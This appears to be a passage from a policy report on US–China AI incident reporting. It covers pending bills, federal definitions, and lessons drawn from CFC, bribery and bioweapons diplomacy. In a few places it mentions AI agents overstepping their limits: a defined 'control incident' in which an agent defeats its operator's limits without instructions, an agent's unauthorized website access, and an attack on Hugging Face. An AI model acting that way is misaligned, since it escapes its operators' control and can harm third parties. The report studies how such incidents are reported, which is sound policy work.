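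By December, Congress had still not passed either the June House bill described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) or the FRONTIER Act from July. In mid-November, the task force was still working on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. At the end of that month, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies decide how, when and what to report. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the reporting process, has argued for a federal framework partly to keep "535 legislators" from writing a law that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

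State laws leave a large gap in incident reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. California's definition mostly covers incidents that injure people or point to a catastrophe. OpenAI did notify the European Union. Even when California receives a report, it may not pass it on.

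Federal specialists would then have to sort the reports. They could use the terms in voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October. In a "control incident", an agent does something significant, without instructions, that defeats the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company suffers harm. The guidance also covers near misses, which can reveal a weakness before it causes damage.

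The obvious place for this work is the Commerce Department's testing center, which the administration has renamed CAISSI. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, the center's staff now also report informally to a White House office. That might get urgent warnings to the president faster, but it could also tempt his advisers to withhold embarrassing ones.

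Analysts expect different thresholds for telling Beijing about an AI incident. Triolo expects an agent's unauthorized access to a website to count, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Anthropic's model had sent its forms to a Chinese consulate, the United States might have had to warn Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but not under Chan's. American officials also need legal authority to share trade secrets that companies tell them, because disclosing them without it is a federal crime. A reporting statute could define what officials may pass on to a foreign government.

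China's government has broad power over companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that several ministries and regulators share oversight of AI, and that many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand a company's records. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the rule mainly covers harm to their own networks, not harm their AI agents cause elsewhere.

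Diplomacy can't make up for missing reports. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies notice 60% of serious incidents and report half of those, and that officials pass on 80% of the reports Beijing should see. Beijing then hears of 24% of the serious incidents it should know about. If officials passed on every such report, that share would rise to 30%. If companies instead reported every incident they noticed, it would rise to 48%.

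Triolo's order isn't strictly necessary. A victim can report an incident, as Hugging Face did, and a company can voluntarily disclose its own. Trump could have called Xi about either case without a new statute. Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, adds that the two countries can share incident reports without having the same laws. He is right, because reports filed under an American deadline of 15 days and a Chinese deadline of four hours could go through the same channel. But a channel that relies on voluntary disclosure will miss incidents at the companies with the most to hide.

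An agreement in principle can also come first and help a domestic rule pass, though it can't work well until the rule exists. Trump and Xi promised to set up the channel before Washington had a reporting duty, and Lee and Hedlin now use that promise to argue for passing the FRONTIER Act.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In the AI debate, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with Moscow on permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and Castro mentions US–Soviet work on nuclear safety. The three histories below are this report's own comparisons, added to examine what happens when the United States adopts a rule first and seeks agreement later.

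In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from almost all spray cans. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), spray cans had accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and the amount used in them fell by about 95%.

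Acting first cost little because other propellants and pump sprays were available and often cheaper, and worried consumers had already turned away from aerosols. The ban did not cover refrigerators, foams and solvents, for which substitutes were harder to find.

The American ban on CFC aerosols did not quickly lead to international limits. A few countries, including Canada and Sweden, adopted similar bans, but the European Community chose a limit on production capacity and a 30% cut in aerosol use. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes the resulting deadlock in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). The United States and its partners wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, the Europeans wanted a worldwide limit on capacity, and each side was asking others to do what it had already done. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits on CFCs.

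The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, nine years after the American ban. It committed its members to halve their CFC use by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Other causes were at least as important as the ban. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, though nobody had yet proved what caused it. American producers began to support international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that Congress or the EPA would otherwise impose stricter rules on them alone. That threat probably did more to bring about the agreement than the existing ban, because it gave American companies a reason to want their foreign competitors bound too.

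Washington also probably didn't need a treaty to justify going further. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites an EPA estimate that the Montreal Protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. They would bring Americans long-term benefits of about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if everyone took part. China joined the protocol only in 1991, after richer countries had set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

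### Bribes for foreign officials

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments, including over $300 million to foreign officials, politicians and parties. In December 1977 Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. The governments of most foreign competitors had no such law, and Germany even let its companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

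American exporters complained at once. In a 1981 survey by Congress's General Accounting Office, more than 30% of the companies with foreign business said they had lost sales because of the law. Companies may have blamed the law for contracts they lost for other reasons, but the economist James Hines also found, in *Forbidden Payment* (1995), that American business activity in countries where bribery was common fell sharply after 1977. An earlier study by John Graham found no effect on America's share of export markets, so the total loss may have been small even if some companies suffered.

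In the 1970s the United States passed a law against foreign bribery and began seeking a treaty through the United Nations, but the treaty effort failed. In 1988 Congress softened the law and asked the president to negotiate with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. More than 30 governments signed the OECD's convention against foreign bribery in December 1997, twenty years after the American law passed.

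The law helped by leading exporters to lobby for a treaty. They couldn't easily get Congress to legalize bribery, so their best option was to get their competitors banned from it too. But the United States had wanted a treaty for two decades, so the law alone can't explain why it got one in the 1990s. In *Values and Interests* (2002), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal stress how moral arguments and commercial interests worked together. Corruption scandals in Europe and the new campaign group Transparency International had made it embarrassing for governments to defend bribery.

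The convention is a seriously limited example for a question about China, which outlawed the bribery of foreign officials in 2011 but has never joined. The complaint about lost business has also persisted. In February 2025 Trump paused new investigations under the 1977 law because he thought enforcing it hurt American competitiveness, and the Justice Department resumed them in June under narrower guidelines.

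### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He let research on defenses such as vaccines continue. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan explain in a 2009 case study for the National Defense University that Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear arms. The advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

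The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, within two and a half years of Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on these weapons in July 1969, but the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped that demand in March 1971. Nixon's decision removed an obvious obstacle, since the United States could hardly have asked others to give up weapons it was still producing. The British draft and the low military value that Americans saw in the weapons also made agreement easier.

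But Moscow cheated by expanding its biological weapons work after signing, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). It hid part of that work behind Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and it was 1992 before President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

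Nixon probably would not have got a better treaty by keeping his weapons. The convention had no inspections, and Moscow was also refusing inspections on its territory in other arms talks. His own advisers saw little value in the weapons he gave up. The failure was treating a signature as proof of compliance. Nixon's public renunciation may also have failed to reassure some Soviet officials. They may have believed that the Americans were cheating, because American intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a continuing secret program, according to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff.

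### How AI differs

| | Time from American rule to agreement | Military value | How others might catch a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 9 years | Little | Traces in the air |
| Foreign bribery | 20 years | Little | Complaints from losing bidders |
| Biological weapons | 2½ years | Low to Americans, high to Moscow | Defectors, accidents |
| AI incident reports | Not yet known | Some | Victims who find the agent |
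| Limits on AI training | Not yet known | High | Hard without inspectors |

The CFC ban took nine years to bring international agreement. If Trump's June 2026 testing order took as long, agreement would come in 2035. Estimates of the American lead in AI run from a few months to two years, so a burdensome rule that took nine years to bring agreement would have to be worth keeping even without one.

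The number of rivals matters too. Members of the Montreal Protocol could threaten countries that stayed out with the loss of trade because so many others had joined. A treaty against bribery was useful without China because German and French companies were among American companies' main competitors. If Britain, Japan and the European Union all adopted an American limit on AI training, it would still not cover China, the most important competitor.

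AI is most like biological weapons in how hard it is to monitor. A data center can hide a forbidden training run, just as a vaccine plant can hide a germ weapon. CFCs are much easier to monitor because, unlike AI models, they can be detected in air samples. In 2018, scientists reported from such samples that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

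Incident reporting is easier to check than limits on training. If a Chinese AI agent entered an American company's computers and Beijing didn't report it, the company might find it anyway. After several cases, American officials would have some idea of how often Beijing failed to report, though they would still know nothing about accidents that stayed inside China.

### Does acting first give away a bargaining chip?

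Negotiators rarely make concessions to get something they already have. If Congress made American laboratories wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, China would get a safer America and more time to catch up, and it could offer nothing in return. This is the free-riding case from the payoff model, and a government that expects it has a reason to hold out.

The missile talks of the 1980s are good evidence for this view. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe unless Moscow agreed to limit its own missiles. The American missiles began to arrive in 1983, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The treaty allowed each side to carry out inspections on the other's territory. If the United States had renounced its missiles in 1979, as many protesters wanted,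 it would have had little to trade for the Soviet ones. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power also helps explain the deal, but he still needed something to bargain for.

Some people want to make a similar trade on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as wanting agreements that would constrain China's AI development in exchange for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". If Congress had already imposed those constraints, the United States would have less to offer.

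In the payoff model's favorable case, a rule is worth 2 a year to the United States if it regulates alone and 6 if both countries do. Over a ten-year period, holding out for the first two years would forfeit 4, and an agreement after that would add 4 a year for eight years, or 32. Holding out is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of agreement by more than 4/32, or 12.5 percentage points. That isn't a high bar, so the objection deserves serious attention even from people who think a rule is worth having alone.

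Delaying domestic rules may not make an international agreement more likely. Washington can use a rule as leverage only if Beijing wants the rule and believes Washington can do without it. Beijing knows that Washington wants reports from OpenAI and Anthropic for its own protection, so it would not believe a threat not to collect them. The American ban on bribery and the threat of more CFC rules even created pressure for international agreement, because companies under a rule at home wanted their competitors to face it too.

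Offering a rival something in return for safety measures also has a problem. Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe takes a sustained desire to solve the problem, and that a half-hearted concession to a rival won't work. The Soviet germ program is an extreme example of a government signing a promise it didn't want to keep. Bessent's team seems to have avoided such an exchange in September. It left export controls out of its proposal for the incident alerts, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

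The objection is much stronger for limits on training, which are more burdensome and which Beijing would value. Even so, Congress could act first by requiring a 14-day wait now and letting the president extend it to 90 days if China adopted the same rule. The initial wait would bring some safety immediately, and the possible extension would leave Washington with something to offer.

A domestic rule requiring American companies to report AI incidents would give Washington information to trade with Beijing. Without those reports, it would have little to offer or withhold. Washington could send Beijing a brief warning and offer more details in exchange for similar details from Beijing. If Beijing sent nothing useful back, Washington could stop offering them, and its own specialists would still use the reports to protect Americans.
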